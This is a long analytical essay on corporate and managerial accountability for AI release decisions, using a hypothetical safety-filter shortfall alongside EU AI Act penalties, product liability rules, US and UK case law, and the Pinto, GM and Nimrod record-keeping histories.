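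Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The Commission must therefore prove at least negligence, but it need not prove whether the provider accepted a gap or overlooked it. A provider should escape a fine if it missed a flaw that no reasonable search would have found.

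The same article covers a provider that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If a lawyer infers from two e-mails that Haverkamp accepted the shortfall and presents that to the Commission as fact, the answer could itself lead to a fine. It would be safer to say that the company has the e-mails but no record of a decision.

For other companies, including providers of high-risk systems, national authorities impose fines under Article 99. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces a version of the article that appears to predate the 2026 amendment. In that version, Article 99(7)(i) lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors that help decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. A hiring company that knowingly broke the Act could therefore be fined more than one that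 broke it through carelessness. Authorities also consider whether the company itself reported the infringement and how well it cooperated, so a company that finds its own oversight has some reason to report it.

Both articles penalise breaches of the Act, so the Commission could not fine Haverkamp's company merely for missing its own 95% target. It would have to show, for example, that the company had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

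### How a company can be at fault when its managers did not know

The AI Act does not specify whose knowledge or carelessness counts as the company's. The EU's highest court has decided this question under European data protection law, and its decision offers an analogy but is not binding under the AI Act.

Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property company with about 163,000 homes, kept tenants' pay slips, bank statements and insurance details in an electronic archive that had no way to delete them. In June 2017, Berlin's data protection authority asked the company to erase documents it no longer needed. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and later planned a new system. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional infringement. A Berlin court closed the case because it read German law as requiring the authority to attribute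 the offence to a particular person in a leading position.

In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the requirement that an authority first identify the person who committed an infringement before holding a company liable. A company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. The Court did require the company to have acted intentionally or negligently, but authorities can establish this without showing that the management did anything or knew of the infringement. It is enough that the company "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it realised that it was breaking the law.

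Applied to AI, this reasoning would make it much harder for a company to benefit from poor communication. Suppose that the release broke the Act and that Tran knew about the filter's result but never told Haverkamp. The company could not defend itself merely by proving that its managers had heard nothing, and the Commission would not have to work out which of five people should have passed the result on. The judgment does not settle whether a company acts intentionally if one employee knows of a problem and another, who doesn't, makes the decision, but negligence would be enough for a fine under Article 101.

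The analogy is fairly strong for Article 101, which uses the same words, "intentionally" and "negligently". The Court also took its points about knowledge from competition cases, in which the Commission imposes the fines, as it does under Article 101. The analogy is weaker for Article 99, which requires member states to lay down their own rules on penalties, while data protection law gives them no discretion over the conditions for a fine. However, the Court inferred that fault was necessary partly because data protection law lists intent and negligence among the factors that affect a fine, and Article 99 does contain almost the same phrase.

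In the Deutsche Wohnen case, too, knowledge was easy to establish, since inspectors had told the company about the archive almost a year before the period covered by the fine. On 9 June 2026, the regional court confirmed the infringement and found that better protection had been reasonable and technically possible, according to the Berlin authority's press release, BlnBDI's *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026). But the court cut the fine sharply, to €900,000. *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* (Lauwereys, 2026) attributes the reduction to the company's cooperation and its work on a technical solution. Both sides could still appeal. A company's work to fix a gap after learning of it can therefore greatly affect the fine, and such work usually leaves dated records even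 when the original decision did not.

### Compensation without proof of fault

A person harmed by an AI product may not need to prove fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must implement it in national law. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool could not use it to claim lost wages unless they resulted from one of those kinds of damage.

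Haverkamp's release in March 2026 predates these rules, so suppose her company launches a new chatbot in January 2027. A man uses it to make a poison and injures his neighbour. To win compensation from the company, the neighbour must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The poisoner's role does not reduce what the company owes the neighbour.

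Whether Haverkamp accepted the filter's shortfall or overlooked it makes little difference to this claim. The company can avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the company cannot rely on its own staff having failed to notice. Managers therefore gain nothing here by not asking questions, which partly answers the worry that judging oversights leniently rewards them for it.

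The company still holds nearly all the evidence. Under Article 9, if the neighbour presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges must consider trade secrets. They can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps if it consists of 2,000 lines of test results. If the company fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company may try to prove otherwise.

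This presumption gives companies a strong reason to hand over records that exist, but does little about records that never existed. The company would have Tran's test results and his e-mail to Haverkamp, but it would have no record of a decision she made on the phone unless someone had taken notes. The neighbour might then turn to another presumption in Article 10, which applies if she faces excessive difficulty in proving her case and can show that a defect is likely. The directive mentions technical and scientific complexity as the main source of such difficulty. A court might also take missing tests into account, but the directive does not require this.

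The company's own 95% target would not settle whether the chatbot was defective, because it might have been stricter or more lenient than the public was entitled to expect. But if the chatbot missed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court would presume a defect. Claims based on fault still depend mostly on national law. Kierans and colleagues note that in early 2025 the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with such claims.

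### When the minutes are silent

Two American company law cases that followed disasters show how missing minutes can become evidence. Both were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, so any money the directors pay goes to the company and not to the victims.

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had five positive tests for the bacterium listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. In 2015 an outbreak linked to its ice cream killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's papers and compared them with the test dates. An outside laboratory had reported listeria twice in the two weeks before the board meeting of 29 January 2014, but the minutes did not mention it. The April minutes recorded that the board had briefly discussed plant operations. The only discussion of food safety recorded in 2014 came in September, when a manager told the board that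 a sanitation audit "went well".

A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system to monitor the company's central risks. They are not liable merely because their system works badly. The shareholder had to show bad faith by showing that the directors either made no effort to create a system or consciously failed to use the one they had. Strine found it reasonable to infer from the documents that Blue Bell's board had made no effort to monitor food safety, which was essential to a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream.

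The minutes mentioned a good audit, so a discussion of listeria would probably have appeared in them too. Its absence suggested that the directors had never heard about the tests, not that they had heard and accepted the risk. Their alleged fault was failing to set up a way to be told about such results.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the 737 MAX in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021), after crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. A flight-control program called MCAS could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing's analysts had concluded that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed that pilots would respond within four. Some employees' safety complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the board, which had no committee responsible for aircraft safety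 and did not regularly discuss it. The company's internal safety review body had no way to report to the directors.

The court allowed most of the claims against Boeing's directors to continue. Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the judge's view that if the documents Boeing had handed over contained nothing to clear the directors, the court could infer that no such evidence existed. This is reasonable because a company defending its directors has every reason to produce a helpful memo if it has one. The shareholders also had positive evidence, an e-mail sent after the second crash in which a director proposed that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. The judge took this as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing earlier.

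Neither ruling established that any director was liable. At that stage the judges had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, and at trial a director could have testified to safety discussions that nobody minuted. The cases also concern long-running neglect. If the directors of Haverkamp's company met once in March and their minutes omit the 91% result, the omission proves little. Two years of minutes that never mention safeguards against weapons misuse would be much stronger evidence, but would still not show who accepted the gap in the filter.

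Delaware law also treats decisions and omissions differently. H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, a chapter in an online legal casebook, explains that the business judgment rule, which keeps judges from second-guessing directors' decisions, applies to actions and not to omissions. The rule could therefore protect a board that discussed the filter in good faith and voted to go ahead, but not one that never discussed it. Shareholders who complain of an omission must still prove bad faith, which narrows the difference. In the Boeing case, the judge repeated an earlier ruling that conscious disregard of one's responsibilities is "more culpable than simple inattention".

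### Destroyed records and records nobody made

Courts can draw a different inference if a missing document once existed. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) governs electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article on the 2015 version, explains that the rule applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may do no more than is necessary to make up for that harm.

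The judge can impose harsher measures only with proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. With that proof, the rule, quoted by the blog e-Discovery Team, allows the judge to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. The committee that drafted the rule explained why it required intent in a passage quoted by the software company Logikcull. People who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably do so because it would hurt them, while people who lose evidence through carelessness, even gross carelessness, may have lost something harmless or helpful.

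The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, and Rule 37(e) does not apply without that duty, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Suppose Haverkamp's company automatically deletes chat messages after 30 days. If messages from early March are deleted in April, before anyone has complained about the release, the rule probably does not apply. If a victim's lawyer writes to the company in late March and nobody turns off the deletion, the company has probably failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the messages, and the judge may let the victim tell the jury about the loss. If a manager reads the lawyer's letter and then deletes the messages by hand, the judge may tell the jury it can presume they would have hurt the company's case.

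Even then, concluding that the deleted messages were "unfavourable" does not establish what happened. They might have shown that Haverkamp knew about the 91%, or that nobody had compared it with the policy. Either would hurt the company in a negligence case, so the jury would not have to decide between them. An investigator who wanted to repair the release process would still need to know which was true.

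Rule 37(e) covers lost records, so it does not apply to a record that nobody made. A court then has no missing contents to make presumptions about and can only ask whether the event took place. The lack of a record is good evidence that it did not if people in that organisation normally recorded such events and searchers have looked in the right places. For example, if a company wrote a signed record for each of its last 40 exceptions, the lack of a record for the next one suggests that nobody made a decision, but it suggests almost nothing if managers settle everything by phone.

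A company that never writes things down has an advantage over one that writes them down and then destroys them. Laws can reduce this advantage by requiring the record, as the EU's Code of Practice does for key decisions, so that not having one is a breach. They can also hold someone responsible whether or not a record exists.

### Naming the responsible manager in advance

The UK takes the second approach with banks and other financial firms. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, regulators approve people for the most senior posts. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. The main record of responsibility therefore exists before anything goes wrong, and it describes the job rather than any particular decision.

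If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can use these statements to find the manager responsible for the activity involved. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, that manager is guilty of misconduct if she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. The regulator does not have to prove that she approved the breach or knew about it. Penalties include fines and bans from working in the industry.

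A similar rule for AI developers would change the inquiry into Haverkamp's release. If her statement covered release safeguards, an investigator could ask, without first reconstructing a phone call, what she had done to make sure that test results reached her and that someone compared them with the policy. She could cite her instructions to staff, the checks she had ordered and the questions she had asked. If she had done none of this, her ignorance would count against her.

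The regime holds a manager responsible for a failure in their area only if the firm broke a requirement and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. For this to work, the statements must leave no gaps in responsibility. In the worked example, the head of safety might be responsible for the filter and the head of operations for account monitoring, with nobody responsible for checking that the two worked together. Regulators would have to look for such gaps before approving the statements, because afterwards each manager could blame the other.

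The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to name risk owners but attaches no personal penalties to the role. The lack of personal penalties matters because a company can accept a fine as a business expense more easily than a manager can accept a ban.

### Should silence count as acceptance?

A stricter rule would presume that the person in charge had accepted any unmet criterion for which the file had no decision. Haverkamp would then have to sign a page about each gap she knew of and search for the ones she didn't, since she would answer for all of them anyway. This burden seems reasonable because she can order a check of all 12 criteria before the release, while an outsider would need years to reconstruct what happened. The rule would also remove most of the benefit of leaving an acceptance unwritten.

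The rule may create a false record. If nobody noticed criterion C, the file would still state that Haverkamp had accepted the risk, and the company would try to improve its judgment when it needed to get better at detecting gaps. Because of the false entry, a regulator might treat a careless breach as intentional and raise the fine, or a board might claim the protection that Delaware law gives to decisions even though it had never made one. Managers could also defeat the rule by signing a page every January accepting all gaps, known and unknown. To prevent this, an acceptance would have to identify the gap.

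The rule is most unfair when staff have hidden the gap. Suppose Tran gets a result of 91% but reports 96% to Haverkamp because he is afraid of delaying the launch. She compares his figure with the policy, asks how many prompts he used, and gets a convincing answer. If the presumption were absolute, she would be responsible for accepting a shortfall that her employee had hidden from her. Competent people might refuse a job on those terms, and those who took it would have good reason to blame someone else quickly.

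A presumption that Haverkamp could rebut would be fairer. She would have to show that she did not know of the gap and had taken reasonable steps to find it, such as having a second person recheck a sample of the raw results. In Tran's case she would succeed. If EU judges followed the reasoning in Deutsche Wohnen, the company would still be responsible because Tran was working on its behalf, so victims would keep their claim against it even though he had lied to his manager.

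Concealment should not always excuse the manager, however. In 2018, a Boeing engineer warned a manager that he had seen the military shut down operations over far less serious safety problems. The manager replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization". Staff who get such answers learn to keep bad results to themselves. If Haverkamp had treated earlier warnings this way, she would have helped cause the concealment, and her claim to have taken reasonable steps should fail.

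Even a rebuttable presumption requires a manager to prove a negative, which is difficult if the people who could support her have left the company. Legislation passed in 2013 for Britain's Senior Managers Regime would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced that provision in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that they did not. This seems the better choice for fines and bans on individuals. The case for shifting the burden is stronger when the only consequence is that the company must pay compensation or correct its procedures.

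The presumption would also do less damage if it assigned responsibility without assuming that Haverkamp knew about the gap. A gap with no recorded decision would go into the file as "no decision found; Haverkamp responsible; history unknown", and an investigator could change the entry if evidence turned up. Once Haverkamp learned of the gap, she would have a short period, perhaps five working days, to accept it in writing or withdraw the model. If she did neither, a reviewer could fairly treat her silence as acceptance from that day, because she would have known about the gap and the deadline.

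## Why organisations avoid writing acceptances down

Ines Haverkamp's signed record would save an investigator months of work, but it would help a lawyer suing her company just as much. It proves when she knew that the filter had blocked 91% of attack prompts instead of 95%. Without it, the company could claim that a busy team had missed the result. A jury would be more sympathetic to that explanation, and it would be hard to disprove if the company seldom records such decisions. Admissions can also be used against a company outside court. OpenAI admitted in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had found one of its own rules ambiguous, and the Midas Project's complaint then centred on that rule.

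### What the Ford Pinto memorandum was about

Managers who fear candid records often think of the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 another car hit a stopped Pinto from behind on a freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly hurt. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. The courts later cut the award to $3.5 million.

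In the popular version of the story, from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford put off cheap improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found them unprofitable. The analysis exists, and Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977) reproduces its figures. Ford estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths from burns, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700. The benefits came to $49.5 million and the costs to $137 million.

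But the calculation covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, while the magazine put the number of Pintos on the road at a little over two million. It also dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that Ford prepared it because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was expected to issue a new rule. The memorandum therefore did not record a decision to accept the risk that killed the Pinto's driver, and cannot show whether anyone at Ford had weighed that risk. According to Viscusi, it still served in court as evidence of Ford's callousness.

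A manager could reasonably conclude from this that a document may be used against a decision it never covered. A line such as "Covers criterion A only", which Haverkamp included, gives some protection in court, but it won't stop a magazine from quoting the rest of the document.

### Do juries punish the analysis itself?

Other carmakers had similar experiences. In 1997 a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan and killed. Chrysler had decided against a stronger door latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion against General Motors (GM) over burns suffered in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, had calculated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Ivey had also written that a human death was "really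 beyond value, subjectively", but this did little to help GM.

The injuries were terrible and the cars may have been defective, so these verdicts do not show that the analyses caused the awards. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tried to isolate the effect of the analyses with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case in which a carmaker had not made a change to an electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per vehicle. Participants learned that the courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. They read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

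In a sequel with 206 people, Viscusi (2002) tried two further versions. The table gives the results as his 2015 article restates them.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the compensation figure | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
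| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: an analysis, with an account of how similar ones had improved other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's own figure of $3 million did worst. Viscusi argues that the figure acted as an anchor, a starting number that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take more care.

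The first row matters as much as the third to a manager deciding whether to write something down. Most participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis, so it faced a smaller award but usually did not escape punishment. That company had also suspected "some risk", so the experiment never compared a deliberate acceptance with a real oversight. A document that put a price on lives raised the awards. Haverkamp's record contains no such price, so it would not give jurors that anchor, although her word "tolerable" might still anger them.

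The summary of an early working paper states that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but the 2015 article reports no change in frequency, so the finding that awards were larger is more reliable. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted the results for the sake of argument but disputed what they meant. Viscusi had attributed them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it was easy to foresee. MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight could not explain why some versions drew larger awards than others. Jurors might instead believe that trading lives against money is wrong, in which case better-informed jurors would not necessarily be more lenient. He also warned that such simulations can reveal a bias but cannot measure its size in real trials.

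Real jurors also hear cross-examination and deliberate together. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a handbook chapter, treats the lack of cross-examination as a weakness of mock trials. Deliberation may not help defendants, though. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book that Viscusi co-wrote, summarises the book's finding that awards become larger and more variable when people decide as a group. The nearest thing to a replication is Viscusi's own sequel, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than the tenfold difference. Whatever the exact figure, a few verdicts like the one against GM are enough to make company lawyers nervous about what engineers write.

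### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM is an extreme example of such nervousness. In 2014 it began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM attributed 13 deaths to the fault, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

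GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, to find out why its ignition switch recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. No witness could name a lawyer who had given that instruction, and the team found no document containing it, but employees had passed it on to one another for years. As a result, many committee meetings left no clear record of who attended or what they decided.

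In a 2008 presentation, GM formally advised employees to "write smart" by replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". A longer list of discouraged words, which Viscusi reproduces from the regulator's settlement with GM, included "dangerous", "serious" and even "safety". Some of this advice is defensible. GM also asked for engineering results and facts instead of speculation, and an engineer who calls a car a "rolling sarcophagus", one of the presentation's examples, has not told anyone which part to fix. But "does not perform to design" could also describe a faulty cup holder, so a senior manager skimming a list of such entries cannot pick out the one that could kill someone.

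In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was someone else's. The nod was neither an oversight, since the people in the room knew of the problem, nor an acceptance, since they had agreed to fix it. Without minutes, nobody can later distinguish the nod from a decision to do nothing or from a plan that people forgot.

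Valukas (2014) told the Senate, in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, that GM's engineers had known about the stalls from the start but did not consider them a safety issue. Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. In February 2005 GM even warned its dealers that a car might stall, and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings. The inquiry did not find that managers had knowingly accepted deaths and kept quiet. GM's documents show that it knew of the fault, but it appears to have overlooked the danger.

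The consumer group Center for Auto Safety disputed this. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the report "an elaborate whitewash" that accepted GM's story of incompetent staff. It objected that Valukas had interviewed nobody about a 2001 decision to use this switch instead of a safer design. Valukas may have been right about the engineers, but because GM discouraged note-taking, it could plead error without being able to prove it easily to its critics.

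Viscusi thinks GM's habits were probably a response to verdicts like the one in the Malibu case, though he concedes that nobody has established the link.

### How legal privilege can hide a decision

A company can also write a candid record and keep it out of court by having its lawyers handle it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. The purpose is sound, since a company that feared disclosure might never ask its lawyers whether a release was lawful.

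Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in *Upjohn* (1981) and also confirmed that ordinary employees' messages to company lawyers can be privileged. Suppose Paul Tran sends the filter result to the company's lawyer and asks for legal advice. The lawyer holds a call with Haverkamp and writes a memo on the options, the risk and her choice. If a victim sues, the company must normally hand over the test data, so the victim learns about the 91%, but the company will probably withhold the memo. The memo is the only document that shows whether Haverkamp knew of the shortfall, which alternatives she rejected and why she went ahead.

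Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not make it privileged, and many US courts ask whether its main purpose was legal advice. A company that withholds documents as privileged must usually list them, with dates and recipients. An entry for 6 March about "filter performance" would suggest that somebody had noticed the problem. In European Commission competition cases, EU courts do not extend privilege to communications with in-house lawyers. If the same approach applied to the AI Office, a company would need an outside law firm to hide a decision this way.

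The arrangement can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. The privilege belongs to the company, so Haverkamp could not produce the memo to show that she had acted carefully unless the company agreed. If the company used the memo in its own defence, it would generally also have to disclose related advice. Warnings can also stay within the legal department. GM's outside lawyers warned that the airbag failures might lead to punitive damages, yet senior attorneys at the company did not take the matter to the general counsel.

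Organisations can avoid most of this by putting the safety decision in an ordinary company record and legal advice about it in a separate memo. Secrecy is also partly a choice. GM published the Valukas report even though its cover is marked privileged and confidential.

### When writing becomes the cheaper choice

An invented example shows how strong the incentive is and what might reverse it. Suppose a company knows about a gap and decides to release anyway, with a 1% chance of causing serious harm and a lawsuit. The lawsuit costs $30 million if the victims can prove the company knew of the gap, and $10 million if it looks like carelessness. Without a decision record, victims prove knowledge from e-mails and witnesses 40% of the time. The average lawsuit then costs $18 million, and the expected cost per release is 1% of that, or $180,000.

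With a record, victims can always prove the company knew of the risk, so every lawsuit costs $30 million. But writing the record also makes the release a little safer, because it sets conditions that somebody has to meet. Suppose this lowers the chance of harm to 0.8%. The expected cost is then $240,000, plus $2,000 for staff time, which is $62,000 more than if the company leaves the decision unwritten.

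| Rule | Expected cost if written | Expected cost if unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $242,000 | $180,000 |
| Victims may not use the record in court | $146,000 | $180,000 |
| Damages are 30% lower if the company disclosed the acceptance before the harm | $170,000 | $180,000 |
| A lawsuit costs $8 million more if there is no record | $242,000 | $260,000 |
| A regulator checks one release in ten and fines a missing record $1 million | $242,000 | $280,000 |
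| Knowledge comes out 80% of the time even without a record | $242,000 | $260,000 |

Each of the five changes makes it cheaper to write the acceptance down, but this result depends on the assumption that the record prevents a fifth of the harm. If it prevented none, the cost of writing the acceptance down in the first row would rise to $302,000, and none of the changes would be large enough to make writing cheaper. A company that wouldn't act on its records therefore has good financial reasons not to keep them.

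The calculation also leaves out the different interests of people within the company. Haverkamp does not pay the $30 million, but she may lose her job if her name is on the record. Joan Brody, who wanted to delay the release, benefits from a record because it shows that she objected. Even when a written acceptance would save the company money, the person who has to sign it may prefer to accept the risk by phone.

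### Protecting honest records

In the table, writing an acceptance down costs a company $34,000 less than not recording it if victims are barred from using the record. Viscusi proposed a similar rule for carmakers. A company would follow the government's procedures for cost-benefit analysis and use the Department of Transportation's value for preventing a death, which was then $9.1 million. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis as a defence, but victims could not introduce it separately. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company ignored that result, the analysis would not be protected.

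Viscusi's plan would be hard to copy for AI because it needs an official method for separating a sound analysis from a convenient one, and no such method exists for estimates of the chance that someone builds a weapon with a chatbot's help. The plan would also withhold from victims the document that best explains what happened. A narrower protection seems better. Victims could read and use the record, and a court could still find the decision reckless, but it could not increase punitive damages merely because the company had weighed the risk in writing.

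### Confidential reports and lighter penalties

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), protects the person who reports a problem rather than the document. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe a problem to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA will generally not penalise reporters who broke a rule if they reported within ten days and meet some other conditions. NASA returns a dated slip as proof of the report.

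One of those conditions is that the violation was inadvertent, so the system rewards people for admitting oversights and offers no immunity for deliberate acceptances. An AI version would help with an evaluation that nobody remembered to run, and Tran or Brody could use it to report a gap that somebody else had accepted, but it would do little for Haverkamp. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of companies releasing the most advanced models. A report about a filter that scored 91% in March would practically identify its source. Still, if staff can report safely, what the company knew is more likely to come out even without a written record. In the worked example, writing the acceptance down becomes the better option once that likelihood passes about 71%.

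Lower penalties for disclosed acceptances suit deliberate decisions better, but a company could disclose an outrageous risk, take it and pay 30% less when people are hurt. The discount should therefore depend on disclosure to a regulator before any harm, while the regulator can still object, and courts should refuse the discount if the decision was plainly unreasonable.

### Heavier penalties for missing records

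A penalty for having no record works only if it is large enough, and GM's was not. US law required the company to tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five days of identifying it. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. The maximum fine for failing to report was $35 million, which GM eventually paid. Viscusi calculates that 13 deaths at $9.1 million each would have justified a penalty of $118 million. He adds that a penalty should rise as the chance of being caught falls. If GM had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the right penalty was about $1.18 billion.

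The same reasoning explains why checks are so effective in the table. A $1 million fine after a one-in-ten check changes the decision more than an extra $8 million that the company pays only after a rare disaster. Regular checks also cover the releases that harmed nobody, which are the majority.

Such a penalty would also fall on companies that never noticed the gap, since nobody can record a decision about something they have missed. That gives companies a reason to look for gaps, but they could also start producing a record for everything, whether or not anyone had thought about it.

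### Records that protect the signatory

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

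*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry for the British government, called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the task became a matter of ticking boxes. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave described the result as "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe" (UK Judiciary, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*). The review concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

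The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case failed to identify the fire risk, so the document was not a written acceptance of it. Four years of paperwork arguably made the oversight worse, because anyone who asked about the aircraft could be told that experts had examined it. The same thing could happen to decision records. If Haverkamp must write a reason for every gap, she will learn which phrases satisfy a reviewer. She may release first and then look for a reason that will protect her later. Her record would then prove that she knew of the gap, but reveal little about why she accepted it.

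People can at least challenge a bad reason that is written down. Haddon-Cave could go through the safety case, find its errors and say which organisations had made them. At GM, Valukas found that "no single person owned any decision" and often could not tell who had sat on a committee. If Haverkamp writes down that monitoring will catch most of what the filter misses, Brody can point out that nobody has tested monitoring at full traffic.

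This reply is right about inquiries, but the challenge to the Nimrod's safety case came three years after the crash. An independent adviser had been involved from the start and did not prevent the errors. A written reason makes a release safer only if someone willing to disagree reads it while the release can still be stopped. Haverkamp's record was signed on 10 March for a release on 12 March, which left Brody two days to review it.

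## How to check that a record is complete and honest

Joan Brody could challenge Haverkamp's reasons for releasing with a weak filter because Haverkamp had written them down. But an auditor who reads only the decisions on file will not discover which ones are missing. To find missing decisions, the auditor has to start from the safety criteria and look for a recorded decision about each criterion the model did not meet.

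### Comparing criteria with decisions

Before testing begins, someone copies every criterion that applies to the release into a list and freezes it. If a criterion changes later, the old line stays and a new one goes in below it, with the date and the reason. Freezing the list matters because anyone who has seen a result of 91% has a motive to prefer a requirement of 90%.

After testing, each line gets a link to the evidence and a result, which must be "met", "not met", "not run" or "not received", never blank. Any line not marked "met" also needs the number of a decision to fix the gap, delay the release or accept the risk. A company can configure its release software to block a launch until those numbers are entered. Someone who ran none of the tests should compare the results with what each line requires.

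Suppose Haverkamp's company kept a full record for criterion A but was less careful about the other two gaps:

| Criterion | Result on 12 March | Decision on file |
|---|---|---|
| A: filter blocks at least 95% of attack prompts | 91%, not met | Decision 41, signed 10 March |
| B: report from outside testers | Not received | A chat message, "fine to go" |
| C: evaluation of monitoring at full traffic | Not run | None |
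| The other nine | Met | None needed |

For A, the auditor can conclude that Haverkamp knowingly accepted the shortfall, and can move on to whether she should have.

A screenshot of one message is not enough to settle B, because the answer depends on the rest of the conversation. Suppose Haverkamp sent "fine to go" to Paul Tran on 11 March. If he had just written, "The outside report still isn't here. Do we wait?", she knew the report was missing and chose to go ahead, though she gave no reason, condition or end date. If he had asked, "All set for Thursday?", her reply proves only that she approved the launch. If Tran wrote "fine to go" himself, the message shows what he thought, but he had no authority to accept the risk.

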